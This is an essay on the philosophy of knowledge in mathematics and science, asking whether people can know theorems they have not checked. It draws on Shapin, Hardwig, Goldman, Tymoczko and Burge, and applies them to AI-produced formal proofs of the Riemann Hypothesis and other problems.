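Mathematicians began asking for common rules before the largest releases. The Leiden Declaration came out of a workshop whose participants modelled it on earlier statements about open science. One of them, Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, told Scientific American that commercial interest leads companies to keep key details private. For example, Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but did not publish the system's methods in a refereed journal until more than a year later.

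More than 8,000 people signed a joint statement after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, complaining that OpenAI had rushed the result out without writing it up properly or citing earlier work. The dispute led to the creation of the Advisory Group, which on 29 September recommended that companies be more open about the models they use. OpenAI consulted the group a week later for the October release and promised to pay for workshops to help mathematicians understand the results. The Association for Human Mathematics was not satisfied and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

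None of these bodies can force a company to do anything. The Clay Mathematics Institute has some leverage because it decides who receives its million-dollar prizes, though OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the one for Navier–Stokes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. The institute's conditions come close to the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described. It waits two years after publication, which gives people time to read the proof, and it awards the prize only if the proof is generally accepted. No journal had published a full account of the Riemann proof by December, so the two years had not begun.

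The Clay Mathematics Institute offered Perelman the prize for the Poincaré conjecture in 2010, more than seven years after his first paper, and he turned it down. There is no Clay prize for the abc conjecture, but Mochizuki's proof of it appeared in a refereed journal in 2021. The proof would have met a rule that required only publication and a two-year wait, but not one that also required general acceptance.

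## Did scientists ever check most of what they know?

The Clay Mathematics Institute awards a prize for a proof only after mathematicians generally accept it, although most of those who accept it will never have read it. Scientists have often claimed a stricter standard. The Royal Society, founded in 1660, took the motto *Nullius in verba*, usually translated as "take nobody's word for it". The phrase comes from a line in which Horace refuses to swear loyalty to any master. The society's members meant that they would settle questions by experiment instead of quoting authorities such as Aristotle. Accepting a machine's unread proof would be a sharp break with the past if scientists had always lived up to that motto.

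### The word of a gentleman

In *A Social History of Truth* (1994), the historian Steven Shapin argues that the Royal Society's early members depended heavily on each other's word. His main example is Robert Boyle, who was famous for his air-pump experiments. Only a handful of these pumps existed in the 1660s, so most of Boyle's readers had to trust his reports. Boyle in turn relied on paid assistants. One of them, Denis Papin, did most of the laboratory work and much of the writing for one of Boyle's late books of experiments.

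Members also wanted to know about comets, icebergs and the deep sea, which few of them could observe. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Shapin found that they decided what to believe largely by what kind of person was speaking, and that they trusted gentlemen. They assumed that a gentleman had no motive to lie because he was free, and was committed to the truth because he was virtuous. A servant depended on an employer and might say whatever the employer wanted to hear. This rule could exclude the people who knew most. Boyle, for example, gave little weight to divers' accounts of what they felt under water, although he had never dived himself.

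The motto still had some effect, since members watched experiments at their meetings and doubted results that nobody could repeat. But Shapin argues that even someone who repeats an experiment relies on others. He once extracted DNA in a laboratory, but to count this as checking what textbooks say about DNA, he had to trust the people who supplied the tissue and labelled the chemicals. He could have tested the chemicals too, but only by trusting other chemicals and instruments.

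### Hardwig's argument

Shapin describes what scientists did. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that it is also reasonable. His argument in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) has five steps:

1. Everyone believes far more than they could gather evidence for in a lifetime. Hardwig's own examples include the belief that smoking causes lung cancer.
2. Suppose Anna has evidence for a claim and Ben has none, but Ben has good reasons to believe that Anna has good reasons for it. Then Ben has good reasons to believe the claim too.
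3. This remains true if Ben could not repeat Anna's research, judge its quality or even understand it.
4. If Ben insisted on thinking everything through for himself, he would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs.
5. It is therefore sometimes rational to defer to an expert and irrational to make up one's own mind.

Hardwig defends the third step by arguing that if Ben's belief were irrational, most beliefs in any complex society would be too, and people would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew.

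Hardwig also says of the second step that Ben's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself. They show only that Anna knows what she is talking about, so the case for the claim is no stronger after Ben hears about her research than it was before. Ben may have heard the claim from Carla, who heard it from Anna, but Hardwig says that such a chain has to end with someone who has the evidence.

Scientists are in Ben's position even within their own fields. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, about particles with a property called charm. William Bugg, one of the authors, told him that building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then examined more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 events and found 47 that involved charm. One group spent about 60 person-years analysing about a third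 of the data. These figures alone add up to about 160 person-years for an article of three and a half pages.

None of the 99 authors could have done this work alone, and many did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article. They were all experimentalists, so they would have needed theorists to revise the theory in light of the results. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

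Hardwig asks who knows the result in such cases. Suppose Anna knows one fact and Ben another. Carla takes Anna's word for the first fact and draws a conclusion from it. David takes Ben's and Carla's word and combines their claims into a final result, which Emma accepts from David. If this is the only way to establish the result, no one person has all the evidence for it. We could say that David and Emma know it anyway, which means a person can know something without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it. Or we could say that only the group of five knows it. Hardwig finds the second option perhaps easier to accept, because it keeps the old idea that a knower must have the evidence, although it means the knower is a group rather than a person.

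He returned to the subject in 1991 in "The Role of Trust in Knowledge", which Rolin summarises in *Trust in Science*. He calls the second step of his argument the principle of testimony, and asks when Ben has good reasons to believe that Anna has good reasons. He answers that Ben needs to know something about Anna's character. She has to be honest, competent in the subject, conscientious and able to judge the limits of her own knowledge. Competence also depends on character, because people need discipline to become experts and keep up with their field.

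### Replies to Hardwig

The most common reply is that indirect evidence is still evidence. If Anna rarely makes a claim like this one unless it is true, her making it raises the probability that it is true, much as a low barometer reading raises the probability of rain. This seems right, and Hardwig's view no longer seems paradoxical once we accept it. But Hardwig anticipated this reply and answered that Ben's reasons still depend on Anna's. If Anna made up her data, Ben's indirect evidence is misleading, however carefully he chose whom to believe.

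Miller, in *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community*, argues that the reply misses Hardwig's point, because Ben needs enough evidence for knowledge, not just some evidence. His example is the 1919 eclipse expedition led by Arthur Eddington, which newspapers reported as a triumph for Einstein's theory of gravity. Some historians think Eddington left out 18 photographic plates without a scientific reason, though another historian has defended the decision. Miller imagines two readers of the same newspaper report, one in a world where Eddington left out the plates without good reason and one in a world where he did the experiment properly. Both readers have the same evidence and the same true belief, but Miller says only the second knows that Einstein was right. The difference lies in the grounds Eddington and his team had for their result, so part of what makes the reader's belief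 knowledge belongs to other people. A critic could answer that neither reader knows, since the second would have believed the report even if Eddington had done the experiment improperly. Miller replies that such cases are common in science, so this answer would leave people with much less knowledge than they normally claim.

Another reply is that scientists can trust each other's self-interest instead of their character. Scientists who cheat risk their careers, so Ben can rely on Anna without knowing whether she is a good person. Hardwig thought that good institutions could reduce the need for character but never remove it. Karen Frost-Arnold adds that this reply assumes someone always catches and punishes cheats. Referees don't audit every stage of the research, and a university or journal can discipline only the people it has power over.

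In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) accepts that scientists depend on each other but denies that they have to trust each other. Ty Cobb's career batting average, one of the best in baseball history, was .366, so he failed more often than he succeeded. A manager would still put him in the team without trusting him to hit the ball. Similarly, a scientist can act on a colleague's report by assuming that he can report on the basis of good reasons and is trying to, without assuming that he has succeeded. This is a sensible attitude to a single report, and scientists who adopt it will look for a second source when they can. But it doesn't remove the dependence, because the scientist still needs signs that her colleague is competent and is trying.

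### Mathematicians who have not read the proofs they use

Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not read. They do this even though mathematics seems the best place to live up to the Royal Society's motto, since anyone with enough training can check a proof without a laboratory. One of the largest of these theorems is the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetries, such as the ways to turn a cube so that it looks unchanged, and the simple ones are the building blocks of the other finite groups, as primes are of whole numbers. The classification places every finite simple group in one of 18 infinite families or among 26 exceptions.

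About a hundred mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups in some 500 papers, mostly between the 1950s and the early 1980s. The proof is 10,000 to 15,000 pages long and would take four to six years to read at ten pages per working day. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the effort, announced in the early 1980s that it was complete. But one part, on "quasithin" groups, relied on a long manuscript that its author had neither finished nor published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled this gap in 2004 with two volumes totaling more than 1,200 pages. Until then, mathematicians had been using the theorem for about twenty years without a complete proof.

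Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out to write a shorter, better organised proof. The first volume appeared in 1994, two years after Gorenstein's death, and the tenth in 2023. By 2015 the leading experts were mostly in their late sixties or older, and they worried that soon nobody would understand the proof well enough to repair it if someone found another gap.

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem rests on a great deal of earlier work. After Andrew Wiles announced his proof in 1993, referees checked the new part closely, and one referee's questions exposed a serious gap, which Wiles repaired with Richard Taylor the following year. But Kevin Buzzard has said he doubts that any one person knows every detail of the whole proof. In 2024, two mathematicians formalising part of the background for a modern version found that the proof of a lemma from the 1960s was wrong. Specialists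 soon found a correct argument elsewhere, so the theorem was never in real danger. Lean has since checked Anthropic's formal proof of the theorem, although this doesn't mean that any person now knows all the details.

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, openly described errors in his own work. While lecturing in Princeton in 1999 and 2000, he found that a key lemma in a paper he had written about seven years earlier was wrong. Other mathematicians had studied the paper in seminars and used it without noticing the error. He found a weaker lemma that was enough for the main results and published a corrected version in 2006.

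Another of his theorems, published with Mikhail Kapranov in the early 1990s, turned out to be false. Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample in 1998 but did not find the mistake in the original proof, so it was unclear who was wrong. Voevodsky was not convinced that the theorem was false until 2013. He concluded that mathematicians hardly ever check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. This practice is closer to the trust between Boyle's gentlemen than to the motto. The experience also led Voevodsky to proof assistants, because he no longer wanted to depend on reputation, including his own.

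### How a novice can choose between experts

Hardwig admits that a layperson who has to choose between disagreeing experts may be stuck. Alvin Goldman took up this problem in 2001 in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" He asks how a novice, who can't judge the subject directly, could have good reasons to believe one expert over another, and suggests five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments the experts give, including how well they answer each other's objections
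2. whether other experts agree with them
3. what people who can judge expertise think of them, including the degrees and posts they have awarded
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Goldman considers track records the most promising source of evidence about which experts to trust, because a novice can often judge an expert's past claims even if she can't judge the present one. Only an astronomer can work out when the next eclipse will occur, but anyone can check the prediction by looking up on the day. If it is correct, people can tell that the astronomer knows something they don't, without knowing how he calculated it.

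Agreement between experts can be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a second expert agrees with the first 90 percent of the time when the first is right and 30 percent of the time when he is wrong. The second expert's agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right by 0.9/0.3, or 3. A loyal follower, who agrees whether the first is right or wrong, multiplies the odds by 1, so a thousand such followers add nothing. For the same reason, a novice wondering about Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture should treat its publication in a journal run by his own institute as weaker evidence than acceptance by an unconnected journal, even if the referees did their work honestly.

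Some of this evidence also applies to machines. A system's track record is still useful evidence, within the limits that apply to any audit, as is the judgment of specialists who have examined it. Agreement between systems is evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Separately written kernels come much closer to this than language models, which often give the same wrong answer.

Arguments are a less useful guide. Goldman suggests that a novice who can't follow a debate may still notice that one expert answers every objection quickly and smoothly while the other hesitates. That could be a sign of knowledge in a person, but language models answer smoothly whether they are right or wrong. Credentials are also less informative about AI models. An examiner who passes a medical student assumes that someone who can answer the hard questions can also do many easier things the exam doesn't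 test. An AI model can pass the same exam and still make a mistake that no doctor would make.

It is hard to say what interests a model has, but the company that released it certainly has some. A novice who had only Alpöge's word for the Riemann proof would have had reason to be cautious, because the proof was released so close to Anthropic's stock-market debut.

### Do machines change anything?

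Even if scientists have always believed things they haven't checked, machines may still make a difference. The 99 physicists relied on computers and on each other, as does a reader of the Riemann proof. But Hardwig's chains had three features that a chain ending in a machine may lack: somebody had examined each link, other people could question that person, and they could blame him if he had been careless or dishonest.

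Actual chains often fell short of this. An author had gone through Voevodsky's lemma and still missed the error, and nobody can question a mathematician who has died. Yet Hardwig's puzzle assumes that each piece of the evidence is held by someone. Anna has one piece and Ben another, so it makes sense to say that the group knows the result. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, large parts of the argument had never been in anyone's mind. Adding people to the group doesn't help if none of them has the missing pieces. One could count the files and the kernels' records as the group's evidence, but that would mean giving up the idea that a knower has to understand the evidence, and saying that the group knows was attractive because it preserved that idea.

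People can question Alpöge about how he worked, but he admits he does not yet understand all the arguments. They can also question Claude, but its answer would itself need checking and may not describe how the model found the proof. People give mistaken accounts of their own thinking too, but a mathematician who has understood a proof can usually defend any step a colleague picks.

Koskinen's argument that accounts of trust in science do not fit opaque AI is about blame. Koskinen first distinguishes trust from reliance. A climber relies on her rope, which can break, but she trusts her partner, who can betray her. Many philosophers think that scientists need trust in this stronger sense, because they can't check everything their colleagues do and have to assume that those colleagues are honest and careful. Scientists also make moral choices on each other's behalf, for example when a toxicologist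 decides how much evidence is enough to call a chemical safe.

Koskinen acknowledges that scientists have long relied on instruments, which bear no responsibility for anything, but says that behind every ordinary instrument there are people whom scientists can trust. Someone crossing a bridge trusts the engineers who built it. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can likewise trust its makers, who do understand it and can answer for how it works. No such person exists for an opaque AI system. Koskinen describes a small printed pattern that makes image-recognition programs report a toaster, almost regardless of what else is in the picture. Researchers designed the pattern to fool the programs, but even they could not fully explain why it works.

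Human minds are opaque too, and no biologist can say exactly how she recognises a rare beetle. Koskinen answers that scientists do not normally accept a claim because of what went on in a colleague's head. They ask for a justification that others can examine, which need not resemble how the colleague arrived at the claim. So she has no objection to opaque systems that only suggest ideas, as long as the justification is separate. A Lean proof is a public justification, and the kernel that checks it is an ordinary instrument whose authors can explain every rule. Her argument therefore applies much more to a model's unformalised claims than to the Riemann proof.

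Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, thinks that Koskinen asks too much even of unformalised claims. Scientists who work without AI also draw conclusions that go beyond their data and may be wrong, so requiring full transparency from an AI system before trusting its output would be unusually strict. This is a fair reply to a demand for certainty, but it doesn't show who would be accountable for the result.

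*Of opaque oracles* argues that dependence on AI raises no new problem of trust, and offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. AlphaFold's developers can't say what each number in the network does, but they can answer for which protein structures they trained it on, how they tested it and which warnings they gave users. A biologist who uses a prediction for its intended purpose can blame them if they hid a known weakness. Similarly, regulators hold drug companies responsible for the trials of a medicine that works for unknown reasons. So responsibility does not always require a full explanation of how something works, which weakens Koskinen's argument when it is applied to systems tested this thoroughly.

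The comparison with instruments works best for a device that does one thing and that people can test against something else. When Galileo built his telescopes, he had no good theory of how they formed images. But people could point one at a distant building, describe what they saw, and walk over to check. These tests gave them a reason to take Jupiter's moons seriously, though some of Galileo's critics pointed out that the tests didn't prove the telescope worked on the moons too. Biologists can test AlphaFold in much the same way, by comparing its predictions with measured structures, and they have reason to be cautious when a protein is unlike any of those structures.

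Such systems, which Žliobaitė (2025) calls learned measurement instruments, still differ from older instruments. The designer of a mercury thermometer bases its scale on the known amount by which mercury expands as it warms. In a learned instrument, the rule for turning data into a measurement is itself learned from data, so the instrument's behaviour depends partly on the data its makers used. If those data leave out some kind of case, the instrument may still give a precise-looking reading for it, with no physical law to support that reading.

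The comparison with instruments is weakest when someone asks a general-purpose model an open question and accepts the answer. A thermometer has a marked range, but nobody has established which questions Claude answers reliably. Unlike a thermometer, a model also gives reasons for its answers, and wrong reasons can still persuade people. Relying on a model is then more like relying on testimony, except that the model has no career to lose. Machery's weaker kind of reliance doesn't fit easily either, because it involves assuming that the speaker is trying to report on the basis of good reasons, and it is unclear whether a model tries to do anything.

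The company that publishes the answer can take over some of the responsibility, as OpenAI did when it withdrew or corrected some of its October manuscripts. Critics could blame the company for releasing them too early. But a reader who wanted to know why a step was true still had to find a mathematician willing to work it out.

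## Does knowing a theorem through a machine differ from following its proof?

Someone who asks why a step in the Riemann proof is true may find nobody who can tell her. She can still run the checking programs on her own computer and see that they accept the whole proof. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a person in her position knows a theorem in the same way as someone who has followed its proof. The argument began with Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, which depended on a computer.

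### Tymoczko's argument

Mathematicians disagreed about Appel and Haken's proof from the start. Appel and Haken acknowledged that its length and its use of computers dismayed some of their colleagues. Appel also remembered an early talk at which the audience split at age forty. The older people could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, and the younger people could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were (Secco and Pereira, 2017, *Proofs Versus Experiments*).

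In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko turned this unease into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A mathematical proof convinces people, a mathematician can survey it, and someone could write it out formally.
2. The four-colour proof is convincing and someone could formalise it, but nobody can survey it, because checking the computer's part by hand would take more than a lifetime.
3. People accept the computer's part because they trust the machine, and they trust it because of their experience with computers.
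4. Running the program is therefore an experiment, and people know the theorem partly from experience.
5. Anyone who accepts the theorem has changed what "proof" means.

Philosophers say that people know something a priori if their reasons for it do not depend on observation, and a posteriori if they do. Mathematics was the standard example of a priori knowledge. Tymoczko concluded that the four-colour theorem was the first theorem known a posteriori, and that mathematics could no longer be considered more certain than natural science. He compared the computer used in the proof to Simon, an imaginary genius whose results other mathematicians accept on his authority.

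Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko uses "survey" for two different things, taking in a proof as a whole and checking it step by step. They suggest using Bassler's 2006 distinction. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if she can grasp why the steps together prove the theorem.

The four-colour proof does better on this second test than Tymoczko's argument suggests. Appel and Haken assumed that some map needs five colours and took the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of 1,482 arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show that if it contains any of these, a smaller map would need five colours too, which is a contradiction. A reader can see why this would prove the theorem even though she can't check all 1,482 cases. When Alpöge released the Riemann code, nobody could check all of it by hand either,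 and nobody could explain how the whole argument worked.

### Is it still a proof, and is it still mathematics?

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician writes an argument that her colleague can't follow, it is still a proof in the usual sense. The same holds if a computer produces the argument by the usual methods. If the argument contains a mistake, it is a failed proof and not a new kind of proof.

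Teller's reply seems right about the word "proof", but it doesn't refute most of the fourth step. Even if the computer's output is an ordinary proof, people who have never seen it may have only empirical reasons to think it exists.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that those reasons are partly empirical but denied that this was new. Someone who relies on a calculation assumes that the method is sound, that the program or instructions carry it out correctly, that whoever or whatever did the calculation made no mistake, and that the reported answer is the one obtained. The same assumptions apply to calculations by hand. A mathematician who multiplies two nine-digit numbers on paper relies on having copied every digit correctly, and she knows from experience how often she makes mistakes. Their view implies that the computer only made an old feature of mathematics more obvious, and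 that much of what people called a priori knowledge was never a priori.

The Swedish logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that a theorem established only by relying on a computer is known a posteriori. But he pointed out that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. "A posteriori" describes the kind of reason someone has, not how strong it is.

The word "experiment" also covers very different uses of a computer. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, denies that relying on machines has made mathematics empirical. He notes that extensive calculations had long suggested that the Riemann Hypothesis was true, and that nobody accepted them as a proof. By 2004 Xavier Gourdon had checked the first ten trillion nontrivial zeros of the zeta function and found them all where the hypothesis predicts, but this did not rule out an exception among the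 zeros he hadn't checked.

Patterns among the primes sometimes hold for a very long run of numbers and then fail. A standard formula called the logarithmic integral overestimates the number of primes below x for every x that anyone has tested. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the formula must eventually give an underestimate, and mathematicians now expect this to happen first near a number with 317 digits. A proof checker that works properly avoids this risk, because it checks an argument that covers every case.

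### Burge's defence

Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that someone can learn a theorem from a computer and still know it a priori. He started from the fact that even someone reading a proof has to remember earlier lines while she reads later ones. Her memory keeps the earlier results available, but it isn't her evidence for them, so she doesn't add "my memory is usually reliable" to the proof as a premise. Similarly, a student needs eyesight to read Euclid, but her knowledge of geometry doesn't rest on the evidence of her eyes.

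Burge extends this to what other people say. He holds that a person is entitled to accept a statement that she understands and that someone presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. By "entitled" he means that she has a right to believe it even if she couldn't defend it in an argument. He argues that intelligible statements normally come from a rational source, and that rational sources normally aim at truth. Burge thinks this can hold for computers too, since people built their own reasoning into them. A user needs perception to receive a computer's result, but her entitlement to believe it need not rest on what she has observed about the machine.

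Many people will find Burge's principle too generous. Someone who reads about a theorem in a newspaper seems to believe it partly because she has learned from experience that newspapers seldom invent theorems. Burge can answer that she learns from experience when to be suspicious, but needs no evidence of the newspaper's reliability unless she has grounds for suspicion. The principle also covers only statements a person understands, so it doesn't entitle someone who doesn't know what the zeta function is to believe the Riemann Hypothesis.

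It also works badly for language models, because they write intelligible text whether or not sound reasoning produced it. Anyone who knows how often a model writes false proofs also has a strong reason to withhold belief.

Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey make a similar distinction in "Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity", first circulated in 2024. They agree with Burge that Appel and Haken gained a priori knowledge, because the program automated reasoning that people already did. Nobody can say this of a neural network, whose workings are opaque. But Duede and Davey think a network's users can gain a priori knowledge if someone attaches a proof checker that automates the way people check proofs. This holds even if the network is entirely opaque and nobody can survey the proof.

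The Riemann proof fits this description closely. On Duede and Davey's view, Claude's word alone would not give anyone a priori knowledge of the theorem, but Claude's proof together with the kernels' checks could. Someone on Tymoczko's side might object that Sutherland used several kernels and repeated his build in a sandbox, which look like an experimenter's precautions. Burge's defenders can say that these precautions removed particular grounds for doubt, as adding up a column twice does, and that adding twice does not make arithmetic empirical. Neither side disputes how reliable the checks were, so the disagreement matters more for the theory of knowledge than for whether to believe the theorem.

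### A proof that anyone can rerun and nobody can read

In December 2026 Duede returned to the subject with the philosopher Silvia De Toffoli in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that for most of history nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Proofs were intelligible, so experts could follow them, and shareable, so experts could pass the ideas on. They think proofs needed both features to justify mathematical beliefs. They say that a proof gives its readers reasons that are not testimony, because any of them could in principle check it without trusting anyone.

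They concede that real proofs fall short of this picture, because mathematicians rely on each other's work and publish proofs with gaps. The usual explanation of why such proofs still establish their conclusions is that someone could in principle write them out formally. This makes formal proof look like the ideal, but De Toffoli and Duede suggest that large numbers of machine-made formal proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

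To test their claim, suppose a programmer named Nadia reads the source code of a small kernel, compiles it and runs it on the exported Riemann proof. She takes nobody's word for the result, because she watched the program accept the file and can explain why it would reject a faulty step. She still relies on her compiler and processor, as someone reading a proof relies on memory, but her reasons for believing the theorem are not testimony in the ordinary sense.

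Nadia could in principle check the proof without a computer. Reading Sernau's compact version would take her roughly seven months. Checking it by hand would take longer, because some lines leave Lean to find several steps and because the proof uses results from Mathlib. But if she were patient, she could apply the rules to each step and reach the end without understanding any of the ideas. She would then have checked the proof herself and still be unable to explain it.

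So even an unintelligible proof can give people reasons other than testimony. De Toffoli and Duede are right that the certified code lacks something mathematicians have always wanted from proofs, but it still provides justification. On this reading, their article is consistent with Duede's earlier paper. A person can know a theorem a priori through a checker and still not have the kind of proof mathematicians value most.

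### What understanding adds

*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) recounts that William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, asked how mathematicians advance human understanding, rather than how they prove theorems, in his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics". He measured their success by whether their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. He thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its correctness, and that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true.

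Thurston illustrates understanding with the derivative, which people can think of as the slope of a curve, a speed, the best straight-line approximation near a point, or a rule for manipulating symbols. A checker can work from the formal definition alone, but a mathematician with a new problem needs to know which of these ways of thinking suits it.

He also described a mistake of his own. In the 1970s he proved one theorem after another about foliations, ways of dividing a space into thin layers, and wrote them up in a condensed style that few people could follow. Other mathematicians left the field, partly because they thought he was leaving little to prove, although he believed plenty of interesting questions remained. Something similar could happen after OpenAI's releases. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express, in *As AI solves complex maths problems,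 researchers ask*, that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes" and left young researchers little time to adapt.

Kevin Buzzard gives a simpler example of understanding in Fortune (2026). If someone told him that 131 × 137 was four million, he would know without a calculator that this was wrong, because two odd numbers can't have an even product. The reason fits in a line:

(2a + 1)(2b + 1) = 2(2ab + a + b) + 1

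Every odd number is one more than an even number, and so is the product of two odd numbers. Buzzard says that someone who understands a result has absorbed it so well that she could reconstruct it from the idea behind it.

The philosopher Alison Hills gave a more detailed account in "Understanding Why" (2016). She thinks that to understand why something is true, a person must be able to follow an explanation, give it in their own words, and get from the reason to the conclusion. They must also be able to do this in similar cases. For example, a pupil who understands casting out nines can adapt it to base eight.

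Hills concludes that a teacher can't pass on understanding just by stating the reason. Paulina Sliwa disagrees. She thinks understanding why something is true is just knowing why, which people can learn from each other like other facts. The Riemann proof seems to favour Hills. A newspaper can tell its readers that the proof adapts Stepanov's method with a chain of theta lifts. If this is correct, readers know something about why the theorem is true, but hardly any of them could use it. Sliwa could answer that they know only a small part of the reason, and specialists who learned all of it would have the abilities too.

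People are also bad at judging how much they understand. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people became less confident that they understood how zips and flush toilets work after trying to explain it. In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented natural phenomena, such as a glowing rock. Those who heard that scientists had explained the phenomenon rated their own understanding higher, though nobody had told them the explanation.

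Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett drew on such findings in *Nature* in 2024 to warn that AI could lead scientists to produce more and understand less, while believing that they understood more. Scientists might also think they were exploring every promising question when they were exploring only those that suited the AI tools. Messeri and Crockett argued from earlier research and did not measure either effect in scientists who use AI. The Riemann code is unlikely to give people a false sense of understanding, since hardly anyone would feel they understood more after looking at it. A model's fluent explanation is more likely to mislead. Readers can test their understanding, as Hills's list suggests, by putting the explanation away and trying a slightly different problem.

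### Using a theorem that nobody understands

A theorem can be useful before anyone understands it. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the clearest gain from the Riemann proof is that results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now hold without that assumption.

One such result concerns how to recognise a prime number. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test, and Eric Bach later worked out how many rounds it needs. To test a number n, one runs a short calculation for every whole number a from 2 up to

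2(ln n)²

If n is not prime, at least one round will show that, provided that the Riemann Hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. A 300-digit number takes about 950,000 rounds. Alpöge's theorems prove the hypothesis for the L-functions that Bach needed, so a number that passes every round is now certain to be prime. The practical gain is small, because since 2002 mathematicians have had another fast test that needs no unproved hypothesis, but nobody had to understand Alpöge's argument to get that gain.

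Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, is in a less secure position. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026) summarises a November *Financial Times* report on how an OpenAI proof from October affected his research. The proof concerns a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems. According to another summary of the report, the proof spared Kim some technical difficulties, but others still have to check it. Kim was glad to have the problem solved, but said he did not know whether anybody understood the proof "even today".

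Work that depends on such an unchecked result is conditional, like the older theorems that assume the Riemann Hypothesis. If OpenAI's proof is correct, Kim's conclusions hold. If it fails, Kim has still shown that they follow from the Hodge result. Readers may forget this condition, because a reference to an unchecked manuscript looks like any other reference, whereas "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true" is plainly an assumption.

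Idrissi (2026), a mathematician in Paris, takes a sensible view of these gains in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*. He says that knowing a statement is true can have enormous value even if the proof teaches him nothing. But if an AI system settled a question that had bothered him for years and he still couldn't see why the answer was true, he would regard the work as unfinished.

### What is missing without an explanation

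Mathematicians can't easily reuse a method that nobody can describe. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney, speaking to the *Guardian*, compared two results that Alpöge had obtained with AI. The first, presented in July 2026, was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials from 1939. Mathematicians soon understood it and learned from it that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. The second, a month later, was enormous progress on Hadamard matrices, which are square tables of 1s and −1s with a special balance between their rows. There was no indication of how this progress had been achieved, so specialists had no method to try on their other problems.

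The Navier–Stokes proof is an example of how such a loss can matter in practice. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University told NPR that a deeper understanding of the equations would probably give mathematicians new tools for complicated flows, which could lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft. An engineer can't get such a model just from knowing that some flow has a singularity.

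A machine may be able to extend a method to new problems before people understand it. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that on 29 November Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's method to some Dedekind zeta functions, which do for larger number systems what the zeta function does for the whole numbers. A check the next day confirmed that the code compiles and rests on three extra axioms, which Axiom Math had declared. Somebody still has to confirm that these axioms match the published theorems they stand for. If they do, the extension will be strong evidence that someone can build on a proof without understanding it. But people would still need to know how the method works to choose the next extension themselves or to see why one fails.

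People also need understanding to judge what matters in a proof. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University told the *Guardian* that the AI proofs she had examined "bury the ideas themselves". Tao, quoted in *The New Indian Express*, says that mathematicians learned almost nothing from what Alpöge and Claude did, and compares it to strip-mining a landscape. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a theorem from an old preprint that he considers his second-best result, although its proof was easy. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to state. Other mathematicians have since used those definitions more than the theorem.

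Someone who understands a result is also more likely to notice when a statement of it is wrong, as Buzzard did with the four million. This matters when people apply the Riemann proof, as they might to a question about repeating decimals. The decimal for 1/7, 0.142857142857…, repeats every six digits, the longest possible period for 7. A 1927 conjecture by Emil Artin implies that infinitely many primes p have the longest possible period, p − 1. Christopher Hooley proved this in 1967 on the condition that a generalised Riemann Hypothesis holds for Dedekind zeta functions, which Alpöge's theorems don't cover. Axiom Math's extension would cover some of these functions, but not most of those in Hooley's proof. A reader who saw only that somebody had proved the "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" might wrongly remove Hooley's condition. She could avoid the mistake by comparing the two statements carefully,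 even if she understood neither proof. But a specialist who knows why Hooley needed those functions would see the problem at once.

### Will somebody make the long proofs readable?

In his announcement, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge predicts that the argument "will be massively simplified, likely immediately". The compact version appeared five days later. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein finished checking it the next day with several programs and found no errors. A formal proof is easier to shorten safely, because a program can confirm after every cut that it still proves the theorem.

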